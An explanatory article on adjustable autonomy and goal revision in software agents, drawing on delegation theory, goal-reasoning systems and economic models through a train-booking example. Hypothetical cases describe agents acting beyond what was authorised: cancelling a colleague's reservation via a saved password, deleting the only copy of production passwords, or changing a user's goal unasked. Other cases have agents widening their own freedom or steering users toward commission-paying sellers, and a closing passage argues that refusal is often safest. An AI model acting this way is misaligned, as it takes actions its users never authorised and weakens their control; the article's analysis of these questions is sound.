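# Adjustable autonomy and goal revision in delegation to software agents

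## What it means to give an agent autonomy over a task

A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf and chooses at least some of its own actions. Under adjustable autonomy, the person who delegated the work, and in some versions the agent itself, can widen or narrow the agent's freedom while the work goes on. Goal revision is a more drastic use of freedom, in which the agent replaces or alters the goal it received, with or without the user's agreement. Researchers who study multi-agent systems (several programs, or programs and people, working together) took up both subjects in the 1990s, and a symposium at Stanford in March 1999 was on adjustable autonomy. Both now matter in practice because agents built on language models send emails, edit files and make purchases for their users.

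### The task and the two parties

Suppose Marta has a meeting in Rome at one o'clock on Friday. On Wednesday she asks the travel assistant on her phone to use the railway's website to buy her a seat on Friday's 8:05 train to Rome. Marta, who hands over the task, is the delegator, and the assistant, which accepts it, is the delegate. Some papers call the delegate a delegee, a contractor or a trustee. Either party can be a person or a program, and if the assistant passes the purchase on to a ticket agency's program, the assistant becomes a delegator too.

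Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. When Marta asks an agent to buy her a seat on the 8:05 train through the railway's website, α is buying on the website and g is that she holds the seat. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and that whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which. Their later paper, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), keeps the pair but allows α to stay undefined. Delegation that leaves part of the task undefined, so that the delegate must fill it in, is called open delegation.

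Marta's explicit goal is the seat on the 8:05, which she asked for. Her implicit goal, which she did not mention, is to be in the room by one. Implicit goals also include things a delegator would want but does not yet know about. For example, Marta might discover after one trip in the quiet carriage that she would always have preferred it.

More recent definitions of delegation cover more than handing over a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear boundaries. Marta's short message gives the assistant authority to spend her money, and somebody has to answer for it if the money is lost or misspent. The question of autonomy is how far that authority extends.

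### Zero, realization and meta-level autonomy

*How Autonomy and Trust Influence Patient Satisfaction Under Dynamic Dependencies* (Stella, Sapienza and Falcone, 2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy and tries them out in a simulated hospital. A delegate with zero autonomy may only carry out the request itself. A delegate with realization autonomy may find another way to reach the same goal, in particular by passing work to other agents, but may not change the goal. A delegate with meta-level autonomy may also negotiate over the delegation and possibly change the goal. These differences become apparent when something goes wrong with the task.

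| What the assistant finds | Zero autonomy | Realization autonomy | Meta-level autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The railway's website is down | Reports failure | Buys a seat on the 8:05 from another seller | Can do the same |
| The 8:05 is full | Reports failure | Tries other sellers for a returned ticket, then reports failure | Can propose or book the 7:35 |
| Track works will hold up the 8:05 until 1:40 | Buys the seat | Buys the seat | Can propose or book the 7:35 |

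In the bottom row, both of the more restricted assistants succeed completely at their task, yet Marta misses her meeting. Even a warning about the track works would invite her to reconsider the goal, and *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) treats the initiative to reopen negotiation as a separate form of autonomy, called meta-autonomy.

An agent with "zero" autonomy still has some discretion because, as Falcone and Castelfranchi point out, it must at least monitor and adapt its own actions as it performs them. "Meta-level" autonomy covers both an assistant that suggests the 7:35 and one that buys it without asking. Stella and colleagues define it in terms of negotiation, yet in their simulation the delegate may change the goal by itself, provided that the new goal is admissible for the patient. A finding about meta-level autonomy can therefore concern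 an agent that asks or one that does not, which users would experience very differently.

Autonomy over means and autonomy over goals are separate permissions, so the three levels do not form a single scale. Marta's employer might insist that staff buy only from the railway's website while leaving the choice of train to the assistant. The assistant could then change the goal but not the means. The more familiar case is an agent with wide latitude over means but no permission to revise the goal. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) adapts scales of agent autonomy for supply chains in which the agent takes over first the execution, then the forming of tasks, then the breaking down of goals, and finally their interpretation, while the human owns the goal at every level.

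Whether a choice concerns means or goals depends on how the delegator words the task. If Marta had written "get me to Rome by one on Friday", choosing between the 7:35 and the 8:05 would have been a choice of means, which realization autonomy covers, rather than a revision of her goal. So some apparent needs for goal revision are faults in the request, which the delegator can fix by stating her actual goal.

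"Autonomy" can also mean self-sufficiency, the ability to act without help, whereas the levels in the table describe what an agent is permitted to do. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, proposes a measure of how far a robot can succeed at its task without help. One of their examples is a thermostat, which needs no human input to keep a room cool but can do almost nothing else. A self-driving car can do much more without help, but by the definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) it is still a delegate as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

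### Competence, willingness and trustworthiness

Whether it is wise to give a permission depends on the agent that receives it. Competence is how well and how fast an agent can do what the delegator asks. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 paper expresses the "how well" part as a degree of ability, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the agent will complete a particular task in a particular context. By this measure, an agent's ability depends on the task and context, so an assistant that handles Italian trains very well may handle Greek ferries badly.

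Willingness is how readily an agent accepts tasks, and more of it is not always better. A ticket agency's program that accepts every order and lets them pile up is extremely willing, but Marta would do better with one that turned her down at once.

Trustworthiness means the properties that justify relying on an agent, but authors disagree about which properties those are. Stella and colleagues define it as competence plus willingness, regardless of motive. By their definition, an assistant that was quick, accurate and always available would be fully trustworthy even if it quietly steered Marta toward sellers that paid it a commission, though Marta would hardly agree. Economists call it the principal–agent problem when a delegate has interests of its own, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as agents act for many people and organizations that do not know one another's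 objectives. Much of the older theory deliberately leaves this problem out. Falcone and Castelfranchi state in their 1999 paper that they ignore any goals the delegate might have for itself, so the conflicts they analyze arise between a delegator and a delegate that is trying to help.

Trust, by contrast, is the delegator's attitude toward the delegate, and it can be too high or too low. Tomašev and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean matching trust to a delegate's true capabilities.

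### Why anyone delegates openly, and what it costs

Even a cautious delegator who would prefer to specify everything may have reasons to leave some decisions to the agent. She may want to save time. Marta could compare fares herself but would rather not spend the evening on it. She may also lack the skill to do the task, and so not know what steps to dictate. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider it fundamental that the delegator has limited knowledge of the world and how it changes. On Wednesday Marta does not know which seats will be free on Thursday night, which sellers will be working, or what the track crews will have done, but the assistant will know when the time comes. To specify the task completely, she would have to write an instruction for every situation the assistant might meet, which would take longer than buying the ticket herself.

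A user can leave the timing open as well as the plan. "Buy it if it looks as though the train will fill up" leaves the assistant to judge whether the condition holds, and so whether to act at all. Developers of language models now design for such vague instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models' behavior, describes agents that fill in the details of underspecified instructions on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the world.

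Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that the more intelligent and autonomous a delegate is, the less promptly and passively it obeys, and the more likely the result is to differ from what the delegator expected. For example, if Marta specifies the train, seller, fare and seat, only one purchase satisfies her request. If she leaves the seller and seat open, and there are four sellers and sixty free seats, 240 purchases satisfy it, though she perhaps had only one in mind.

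Most of the 240 would suit Marta perfectly well. A result that surprises the delegator is not necessarily a worse one, and the 7:35 might surprise Marta and save her meeting. More freedom can therefore lead the delegate to follow the delegator's expectations less closely but serve her goals better. Over-autonomy begins at the point where additional freedom, whether the delegator granted it or the delegate took it, no longer serves those goals. Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument establishes that there is a trade-off, but not where that point lies.

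### Proposing a goal, changing it, and exceeding the request

People can easily confuse three kinds of behavior when they say an agent is doing "too much". One example is the Friday when the 8:05 is full.

The assistant might write back with a proposal, telling Marta that the 7:35 has seats and asking whether it would work for her. Her goal stays the same until she changes it, but the message interrupts her, and the 7:35 may sell out before she looks at her phone.

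The assistant might instead buy the 7:35 and tell her afterwards, in which case it has changed the goal. Even if it guessed her implicit goal correctly, she may not have allowed it to act on that guess. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises this difficulty for robots, asking whether a person has implicitly consented when a robot infers their goal and acts without a request.

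The assistant might instead find a saved password for the company's travel account, cancel a colleague's reservation, and give Marta the seat. The goal is unchanged and Marta gets what she asked for, but the action is out of scope because her request, reasonably read, did not authorize it. Realization autonomy lets a delegate choose only among the means that the request authorizes.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define overeager actions for programs that write and run code. An action is "overeager" if the user's prompt does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a place listed beforehand as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. The definition does not depend on whether the agent finished its task. In their leading example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that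 holds two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some production passwords. An agent that deleted the junk files and the password file would pass a test that measured only task completion, even though it had destroyed the passwords. Qu and colleagues call this a problem of authorization rather than capability.

Whether an action falls within the scope of a request can depend on details the request leaves out, such as whether the action can be undone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) considers an instruction to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the instruction, but deleting it permanently is harder to justify. In a second example, an agent makes the same calendar edit in response to two different requests. The edit is within scope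 if the user asked to move a meeting to three o'clock, but exceeds it if the user asked the agent only to look for conflicts and report them.

A change of goal can also be an out-of-scope action, depending on what the delegator authorized. If Marta never gave the assistant meta-level autonomy, buying the 7:35 unasked is both, because she did not authorize that purchase. If she did give it that autonomy, the purchase is a change of goal but within scope. An agent can also go far out of scope without changing the goal, as the example of the cancelled colleague shows. For any episode, it is therefore worth asking both whether the delegate was still pursuing the goal it received and whether the delegator had authorized each thing it did.

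### Who may adjust the delegate's freedom

Marta doesn't have to settle all this on Wednesday. If the assistant buys a bad ticket, she can start requiring her approval for every purchase, then stop after ten good ones. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) call adjustment bidirectional because the delegate's freedom can increase or decrease, multidimensional because a delegator can tighten control over results without changing the delegate's freedom to choose a plan, and bilateral because the delegate can make adjustments too. In their account, a delegator changes the delegate's autonomy because of a crisis of trust, while a delegate changes its own because it has more or less confidence in itself or the circumstances than the delegator had.

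Even with quite simple machines, either the user or the machine itself can reduce the machine's autonomy. Goodrich and colleagues mention a clothes dryer that adapts its heat to the dampness of the load until its owner forces a fixed setting, and an aircraft's autopilot that disengages when it can no longer guarantee the flight path.

When a delegate narrows its own freedom, the delegator usually loses some time, although an autopilot that disengages at a bad moment can do much more harm. A delegate that widens its freedom is doing what the delegator may have meant to prevent, and whether that counts as initiative or overstepping depends on what she agreed to beforehand. Autonomy can also be adjusted when one delegate passes authority to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a scheme for managing agents' permissions, allows a delegate to pass on part of its authority and stresses that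 the scope can shrink along the way. Marta's assistant could let the ticket agency's program make one purchase up to a set price, without giving it access to the rest of her account.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

How much freedom a delegate should have is partly a conceptual question and partly an empirical one, so the evidence is of several kinds. Conceptual theory can show which permissions exist and what conflicts they make possible, but not how often any of this happens. Its value depends on whether its distinctions hold up and cover the cases. Researchers use mathematical models to work out when a delegator gains by granting discretion, or when an agent should act, ask or hand over control. The conclusions follow from the models' assumptions, so their relevance depends on whether real delegators and delegates resemble the modelled ones. Simulations let researchers study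 interactions among many agents of varying competence and willingness, which soon become too complex to solve on paper. Readers need to check how much of a simulation's result comes from the designer's choice of rules and rewards.

Experiments and surveys show what people delegate and how they react when a delegate departs from the request, though volunteers in a laboratory may have little to lose. Tests of language-model agents put real systems in constructed situations and count how often they ask, exceed the request or change the goal, but the agents may behave differently outside the test. Records of agents in use can establish that a failure is possible when the stakes are real, but they seldom show how often an agent had the same freedom and nothing went wrong.

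## The theory of delegation and of help beyond the request

Much of this vocabulary comes from a theory that Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed in Rome between 1998 and 2001. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), they started from the idea that an agent carries out tasks on someone's behalf, so a theory of agents needs a theory of delegation. They wanted to derive levels of autonomy from levels of delegation, and to explain cooperation in terms of one party delegating a goal and the other adopting it. In their sense, a delegate adopts a goal if it has the goal because the delegator has it, and only for as long as the delegator does. If Marta called off her trip, an assistant that had adopted her goal would stop looking for trains.

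### Reliance with and without an agreement

Delegation in this theory does not require a request. Suppose Marta's colleague Paolo prints the papers for every Friday meeting, and she counts on him to do it this week too. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. Marta wants the papers printed. She believes that Paolo can print them, intends to, and will do so in time, and she prefers to get them through him. (Preferring, in their sense, includes believing that she depends on him, a relation they later studied across networks of agents.) These conditions make up her trust in Paolo. She relies on him once she also has the goal of getting the papers through him and the goal of not printing them herself. Paolo need not know any of this, and he breaks no promise if he stops printing and her plan fails.

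Strict delegation rests on an agreement, like the one between Marta and her travel assistant. Before they agree, Marta wants the seat, believes the assistant can get it and prefers that the assistant do so, while the assistant believes it can. Once they agree, all of this becomes mutual belief, meaning that each party believes it and believes that the other does too. The agreement adds further mutual beliefs, including that the assistant has committed itself to Marta, knows that the seat is her goal and intends to get it for her. If the assistant then does nothing, Marta can complain to it, whereas she could not fairly complain to Paolo.

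*Delegation as a communicative act* defines delegation more narrowly, as a speech act directed at the delegate. Under this definition, Marta delegated nothing to Paolo. The narrower definition is closer to ordinary usage and fits nearly everything people ask of software. The broader one also covers programs that rely on each other without exchanging messages, as when one reads a file that another happens to update every night. Strict delegation matters more for questions about autonomy, because Marta gave Paolo no permission that he could exceed.

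Marta and the assistant may sincerely agree on a purchase even though she thinks she has specified all of it and the assistant treats the choice of seller as open. Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that the two parties can interpret the same task at different levels of detail, and so disagree later about what the delegate was free to decide.

### Who checks the result

Someone may also need to check that Marta holds a valid seat. She can check herself, leave it to the assistant, ask a third party such as her company's travel office, or skip the check. Falcone and Castelfranchi list these four possibilities and note that the parties may never discuss them, because their roles or past dealings already imply which one applies.

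By their measure, the assistant becomes more autonomous when Marta has it check its own work or stops checking altogether, even if she changes none of its permissions. This seems right, since two assistants with identical permissions differ in how freely they can act if somebody looks at the work of only one. What the check covers also matters. Falcone and Castelfranchi say it should include the execution of the action. A travel office that confirmed only that Marta had a seat would not notice that the assistant had cancelled a colleague's reservation to get it.

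### Five levels of help

A delegate that understands the plan behind a request can do more than the delegator asked, or something different. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper distinguishes five levels of help by comparing the task delegated with the task the delegate takes on. Suppose again that Marta asks for a seat on Friday's 8:05 to Rome, bought through the railway's website. She has forgotten her hospital appointment at eight that morning. The assistant can read her calendar, and a 9:10 train would still reach Rome before one.

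| Level of help | What the assistant buys | Delegated action | Delegated result | Goal revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal help | The 8:05 seat, on the railway's website | Performed | Achieved | No |
| Overhelp | The same, plus a taxi from the station to the meeting | Performed | Achieved, with something added | No |
| Critical help | The 8:05 seat, from another seller | Changed | Achieved | No |
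| Critical overhelp | Another seller's package of the 8:05 seat and a taxi | Changed | Achieved, with something added | No |
| Hyper-critical help | A seat on the 9:10 | Not performed | Not fully achieved | Yes |

In overhelp, the assistant recognizes that the seat is part of a larger plan and takes on more of that plan. In hyper-critical help, it sacrifices what Marta asked for to serve a goal or interest she failed to consider.

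Overhelp does not change the delegated goal, but it can still be out of scope, as with the taxi, which Marta never agreed to pay for. The three levels of autonomy also do not cover it, because the taxi is neither another means to the delegated goal nor a change to that goal. A delegator who sets permissions only by those levels has not decided whether the assistant may add to what was requested.

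The case of the track works, which would hold up the 8:05 until 1:40, is harder to classify. If the assistant buys the 7:35 instead, it serves a goal that Marta certainly did consider, so the definition of hyper-critical help does not quite fit. One could call it critical overhelp, because the assistant takes on the larger goal of getting her to Rome and changes the plan for reaching it. If so, critical overhelp can sacrifice the delegated result, and the last column of the table would need a "sometimes". Falcone and Castelfranchi's wording allows either reading. Under both, the assistant has revised the goal, because it gave up the seat Marta asked for.

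The list of types of help has changed. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, include sub help, in which the delegate satisfies only part of the request. Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, add critical-sub help, in which the delegate satisfies part of the request by a different plan, and leave out hyper-critical help. Sub help can conceal a goal revision. If Marta asks for a return ticket and gets a single, the assistant may have failed to find a return, or it may have decided that a single would do. It has lowered the goal only in the second case, but the ticket is the same in both.

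Falcone and Castelfranchi argue for going beyond literal help because the delegator's knowledge is limited. Her request may be impossible, useless, self-defeating or damaging to her other goals, or there may be a better way to meet her needs. Tomašev and colleagues describe the opposite tendency, using the term "zone of indifference" from organization theory for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without critical thought or moral scrutiny, and so follows literally even when they are bad.

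Deeper help, however, depends on guesses that literal help does not require. Buying the 9:10 is a good idea only if the calendar entry is still current, Marta has not decided to skip the appointment, and she has no other reason to arrive early. If the assistant is 90% sure of each, and the three are independent, it has about a 73% chance of being right about all three.

### Conflicts with a delegate that means well

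Falcone and Castelfranchi use "collaborative conflict" for cases in which the delegator objects even though the delegate understood the request and wants to help. Their 2000 paper leaves out disputes about monitoring.

Some of these conflicts come from a lack of coordination. If Marta has already asked Paolo to arrange a taxi, the assistant's overhelp produces a second one and wastes money. Worse, if the assistant moves her to the 9:10 without telling Paolo, his driver will be waiting for the wrong train. The theory implies that such accidents are hard to avoid. When a delegator divides a plan among several agents and lets each work out its own part, nobody may know the whole plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this as a source of flexibility, but it also means that an agent can interfere with arrangements it cannot see.

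The delegator and the delegate may also expect different results from the delegate's action. The assistant buys the 8:05 seat from another seller, believing the ticket is just as good. Marta knows that passengers have to collect that seller's tickets from a counter that opens at nine. Such a conflict can arise even when the delegator is wrong. If Marta were mistaken about the counter, she would still object, but the assistant would serve her better by ignoring her.

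Or she may object because the assistant was not entitled to take the initiative, even if she likes the outcome. Falcone and Castelfranchi say a delegate is entitled to do something if it is common knowledge between the two parties that the delegator is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. A correct guess about what Marta would accept is not enough, because she must know that she has made the commitment and the assistant must know that she knows. By this definition, a robot that infers a person's goal cannot treat the inference alone as implicit consent to act on it, although a shared history of accepted initiatives might create the entitlement.

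Greater competence helps with only some of these conflicts. A more capable assistant would know about the ticket counter and might think to ask about the taxi, but being more capable would not entitle it to change Marta's train. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* raises the concern that people may delegate authority based on how competent a robot seems rather than on what they have consented to.

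Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most collaborative conflicts to end quickly, because the delegate means to help and the delegator has normally entitled it to help, explicitly or implicitly. They expect serious trouble mainly in organizations and between people in different roles. They offer no data for either claim. Their optimism is plausible for colleagues who have worked together for years, but much less so for a program that a user installed last week.

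### Executive, planning and goal autonomy

The 1999 paper defines its own three kinds of autonomy. Under executive autonomy, the delegate decides only how to execute a plan that the delegator has fully specified. Under planning autonomy, it may choose its own plan for reaching the delegated goal. Under goal autonomy, it may have or find goals of its own.

Executive autonomy corresponds closely to zero autonomy, and planning autonomy corresponds closely to realization autonomy. The match is not exact, because a request to a delegate with zero autonomy may leave small details open, such as which seat to take.

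Goal autonomy differs from meta-level autonomy. An assistant with a goal of its own, such as earning commissions, might carry out Marta's request exactly as given, while one with no goals beyond hers might still move her to the 9:10. The theory's nearest equivalent of meta-level autonomy is permission to give hyper-critical help, together with what the 2001 paper calls meta-autonomy, the freedom to reopen negotiation. Castelfranchi and Falcone later listed goal autonomy, autonomy in delegation, discretion and control autonomy separately, and treated all autonomy as relative to a particular goal and to whoever the agent might otherwise depend on. Evidence about agents that invent their own goals is therefore of little use for understanding agents that renegotiate someone else's.

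### Adjusting freedom as trust changes

In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi described delegation at a single moment and left its dynamics for later. They addressed these in 2001, describing adjustment as bilateral, bidirectional and multidimensional. Marta and the assistant can each narrow or widen the assistant's freedom. The assistant narrows it by asking about unfamiliar refund terms after she has told it to go ahead, and widens it by switching sellers after she has named one.

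The 2001 paper lists several sources of autonomy that the parties can adjust: the openness of the delegation, the initiative allowed in reopening negotiation, the degree and kind of control, and the strength of the delegation, which concerns how the two parties interact. For example, Marta could let the assistant choose any seller while starting to check every receipt.

The link to trust explains why Marta would adjust one dimension and not another. In the 1999 account, trust has parts, and to delegate openly she must trust the assistant to find a plan, choose among plans, persist with its choice, secure what it needs, and check its own performance. If it finds excellent fares but keeps picking nonrefundable ones, she has reason to let it keep searching but make the choice herself. A crisis of trust should therefore lead the delegator to restrict the delegate's freedom only in the area where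 it failed.

Trust is probably not the only reason, though. Marta might insist on approving a 400-euro flight but not a 20-euro train ticket, even though her opinion of the assistant is the same in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, which holds that the best organizational structure depends on circumstances. Those circumstances include the stakes and the effort of supervision. Saying that she trusts the assistant less with larger sums would make "trust" little more than another name for her decision.

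A delegate adjusts its autonomy when it disagrees with how much it was trusted, and sometimes it has good grounds. For example, the assistant may know that the railway's website is down, which Marta did not foresee. Self-confidence is a much weaker reason, because an agent that overestimates its ability will tend to give itself more freedom in the very tasks where it ought to stop and ask. The theory contains no safeguard against this.

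An agent can also act with its future autonomy in mind. The survey *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that agents can model how their behavior affects future delegation, but cautions that gaining more autonomy should not replace respecting the limits the user chose.

### Agents that select and change their own goals

The theory of help classifies changes of goal but gives no procedure for deciding when to make one. Research on goal reasoning, a field concerned with agents that select and change their own goals, supplies several. In the model known as goal-driven autonomy, the agent's planner produces expectations along with each plan, and the agent then repeats four steps:

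1. It compares what it observes with what it expected, and records any discrepancies.
2. It generates possible explanations for them.
3. It nominates goals that would make sense if an explanation were true.
4. It decides which goals to add, drop or modify, and passes the result to the planner.

In Marta's case, the assistant expects the 8:05 to arrive before one but finds a notice that it will arrive at 1:40. It attributes the discrepancy to track works, proposes "get a seat on the 7:35" as a goal, and drops the 8:05. An ordinary planner would keep looking for ways to get her onto the 8:05. ARTUE, an early agent built on this model, responded to unexpected events better than a system that could only replan.

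An agent must notice a discrepancy before it can explain it and revise its goals. In tests of an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software failed to determine the vehicle's motion correctly. The vehicle strayed far off course, but the software never reported this to the goal-reasoning agent, so the agent had no discrepancy to explain.

The choice among goals is the part that matters most to a delegator. ARTUE's designers wrote rules for it by hand, so the agent could respond only to situations they had anticipated. A later version, M-ARTUE, replaced the rules with three general motivators: a social one for pursuing the operator's goals, one for conserving resources and options, and one for exploring. For each candidate goal *g* it calculates

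score(*g*) = Σₘ *u*ₘ(*s*) · *f*ₘ(*X*),

where *u*ₘ(*s*) is the urgency of motivator *m* in the current state *s*, and *f*ₘ(*X*) measures how well the sequence of states *X* that the agent expects on the way to *g* would satisfy that motivator. The agent pursues the goal with the highest score.

As an invented example, suppose a Mars rover begins its mission with urgencies of 0.4 (social), 0.2 (resources) and 0.9 (exploration). Driving to the operator's destination satisfies the three motivators to degrees 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and so scores 0.68. Visiting an unknown crater satisfies them to degrees 0, 0.5 and 1, and scores 1.0, so the rover goes to the crater. Social urgency grows the longer the rover goes without achieving any of the operator's goals, while exploration urgency falls. When social urgency is 0.9 and exploration urgency is 0.4, the operator's destination scores 1.08 and the crater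 0.5, so the rover drives to the operator's destination.

In simulated rover missions at three levels of difficulty, M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE, even though it lacks ARTUE's hand-written rules for selecting goals. But M-ARTUE also weighs considerations other than its operator's goal, and these can outweigh it. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call that goal autonomy. It is not hyper-critical help, because the crater serves none of the operator's interests.

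Goal refinement, another model, retains more of the original request. An agent formulates a goal with constraints, selects it, generates plans for it, commits to one, and carries it out while monitoring progress. If progress falls outside the expected bounds, the agent can continue, drop the goal, or return to an earlier stage to repair the plan, defer the goal, or reformulate it. One such system, GRIM, directed two simulated vehicles that had to survey an airport and two office buildings after a disaster. It measured its uncertainty by how much of the search route remained and set limits on how much could remain at any time. An operator could therefore see which limit had triggered a change.

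Designers can also limit the whole process. In a related system, software generates each vehicle's controller from a formal specification, and the controller satisfies its safety constraints whichever goal the system selects, as long as the vehicle senses its surroundings correctly. A user could set similar limits in plain language, such as allowing any train that arrives before one o'clock and costs less than 80 euros. The 2026 survey recommends this kind of control for modern agents, so that users can constrain their choices without specifying every action.

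Goal-reasoning researchers have also proposed "rebel agents", which may object to a goal or refuse it, for example because they have information the operator lacks. None of Falcone and Castelfranchi's five levels covers outright refusal. Yet refusing and explaining why would often be the safest response to a bad request, since it leaves the decision with the delegator.

### Predictions and missing quantities

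Unlike a pure classification, the theory makes predictions that researchers could test. It predicts that delegates will depart from expectations more often as requests become less specific, and that unannounced initiatives will cause more trouble when several agents share a plan than when one agent handles everything. It also predicts that delegators will respond to a failure by restricting only the freedom that led to it.

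All of them concern direction rather than size. Falcone and Castelfranchi do not estimate how often each level of help leaves the delegator better off, or how often a collaborative conflict becomes serious. Where they introduce a number, they leave its value open. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, an agent has the power to do a task if its degree of ability exceeds a threshold σ, which they describe only as high. That paper also leaves autonomy to future research. To decide whether the assistant should buy the 9:10 without asking, Marta would need to know how likely it is to be right, how much she gains if it is, how much she loses if it isn't, and how much of her time and attention a question would take.

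## Mathematical models of how much discretion to grant

Economists have studied a simplified version of Marta's choice, which they call the delegation problem, since the 1970s. Bengt Holmström set it out in *On The Theory of Delegation*. A delegator has to make a decision, and a potential delegate knows the situation better than she does but wants something slightly different. She cannot pay the delegate to want what she wants, so she can only choose which decisions to permit.

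### A biased delegate and a cap

Suppose Marta has her train ticket and needs a taxi to the station. The right amount of spare time depends on the traffic and could be anything from zero to 60 minutes, with every amount equally likely as far as she knows. Her assistant can see the traffic, but it always prefers six minutes more than she would, because its developer hears complaints about missed trains and none about long waits on platforms.

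*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) solves a problem of this form. Let *x* be the spare time, in hours, that would suit Marta best, with *x* uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the booking allows *a* hours, her loss is (*a* − *x*)². The assistant prefers *x* + *b* hours, where *b* is its bias, here 0.1.

If Marta decides alone, her best choice is to allow half an hour, and her expected loss is the variance of *x*, 1/12, or 0.083. If she gives the assistant full freedom, it chooses *x* + 0.1 whatever the traffic, and her loss is *b*², or 0.010. Her own guess would typically be off by about 17 minutes, while the assistant's choice is always off by six. Giving the assistant full freedom is better than deciding alone as long as *b* is below 0.289.

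Marta can do better still by capping the assistant's choice, ideally at 1 − *b*, or 54 minutes. The cap changes the choice only when the assistant would otherwise pick more than 54 minutes, which means the right amount is between 48 and 60. The middle of that range is 54, so on those days the cap replaces an inflated choice with the best single guess. Her expected loss falls to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, or about 0.0087.

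This gain is small but grows with the bias. The table applies Ottaviani's formulas to four delegates and includes the option of asking the delegate for advice.

| Bias *b* | Full freedom | Cap at 1 − *b* | Asking for advice | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (3 minutes) | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 (6 minutes) | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 (12 minutes) | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
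| 0.3 (18 minutes) | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In the bottom row, the assistant is too biased for full freedom, but with a cap it is still much better than no assistant. A capped assistant remains worth using until *b* reaches 0.5. An agent that does badly with full freedom may therefore still be worth using with limited freedom.

A simple cap is not always the best limit. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Ball and Gao (2024) study a delegate that must make an effort to gather information before choosing, and find that the best limit can be a cap combined with a ban on some range of choices below it. An assistant that had not checked the traffic would pick a middling option, so it has more reason to check if Marta rules those options out.

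### Adding incompetence

Suppose the assistant no longer reads the traffic perfectly, and its choice includes a random error, independent of the traffic, with mean zero and variance *s*². With full freedom, Marta's loss is then *b*² + *s*². One can read *b* as untrustworthiness, in the narrow sense of wanting something different from what she wants, and *s* as incompetence. With *b* at 0.1, full freedom is worse for her than none once *s* exceeds about 0.27, or 16 minutes.

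Because the two terms are squared and added, the larger one accounts for most of the loss. If *s* is 0.2, removing the bias lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.04, while halving the error lowers it to 0.02. An expert with some bias can therefore be a much better delegate than an unbiased agent that makes large errors.

It also matters whether the delegate knows how unreliable it is. In Ottaviani's version of the noisy case, the delegate sees the true state with probability *t* and otherwise sees a random number, without knowing which it has seen. A delegate that allows for this moves its choice toward the middle, and the delegator loses (1 − *t*²)/12 + *b*². With *b* at 0.1, Marta should give such a delegate full freedom if *t* is above about 0.35. If the delegate instead treated every reading as correct, the loss would be (1 − *t*)/6 + *b*², and *t* would have to exceed 0.56. Both delegates have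 the same information, but when *t* is between those two figures, Marta should give full freedom only to the one that allows for its own errors. This quantifies the earlier worry about agents that widen their own freedom out of self-confidence.

### Delegating or asking for advice

Marta could also keep the decision and ask the assistant what it recommends. In the table, this is worse than full freedom in every row except the last, even though it looks safer.

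An adviser that expects a correction changes its advice. If Marta subtracted six minutes from every recommendation, the assistant could get the amount it prefers by adding twelve to the right amount, and she would then have reason to subtract twelve. No exact figure is credible, so the assistant can give only coarse advice. With *b* at 0.1, the most informative advice that it has no reason to distort is whether the right amount is above or below 18 minutes. Marta then allows 39 minutes if it is above and nine if it is below. When the right amount is exactly 18, the assistant prefers 24, which is equally far from 39 and nine, so it gains nothing by misleading her. But Marta doesn't learn most of what the assistant knows, and her expected loss is three times what it would be if she gave it full freedom.

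Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a delegator does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. If Marta already knew the traffic to within two minutes, she would have no reason to accept a six-minute bias. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually lowers the delegator's expected payoff, unless the conflict is extreme. This raises doubts about the common safeguard of having users approve each action. A plausible reason is that a delegate that can be vetoed proposes what it expects to be approved, so the delegator learns less from its proposals.

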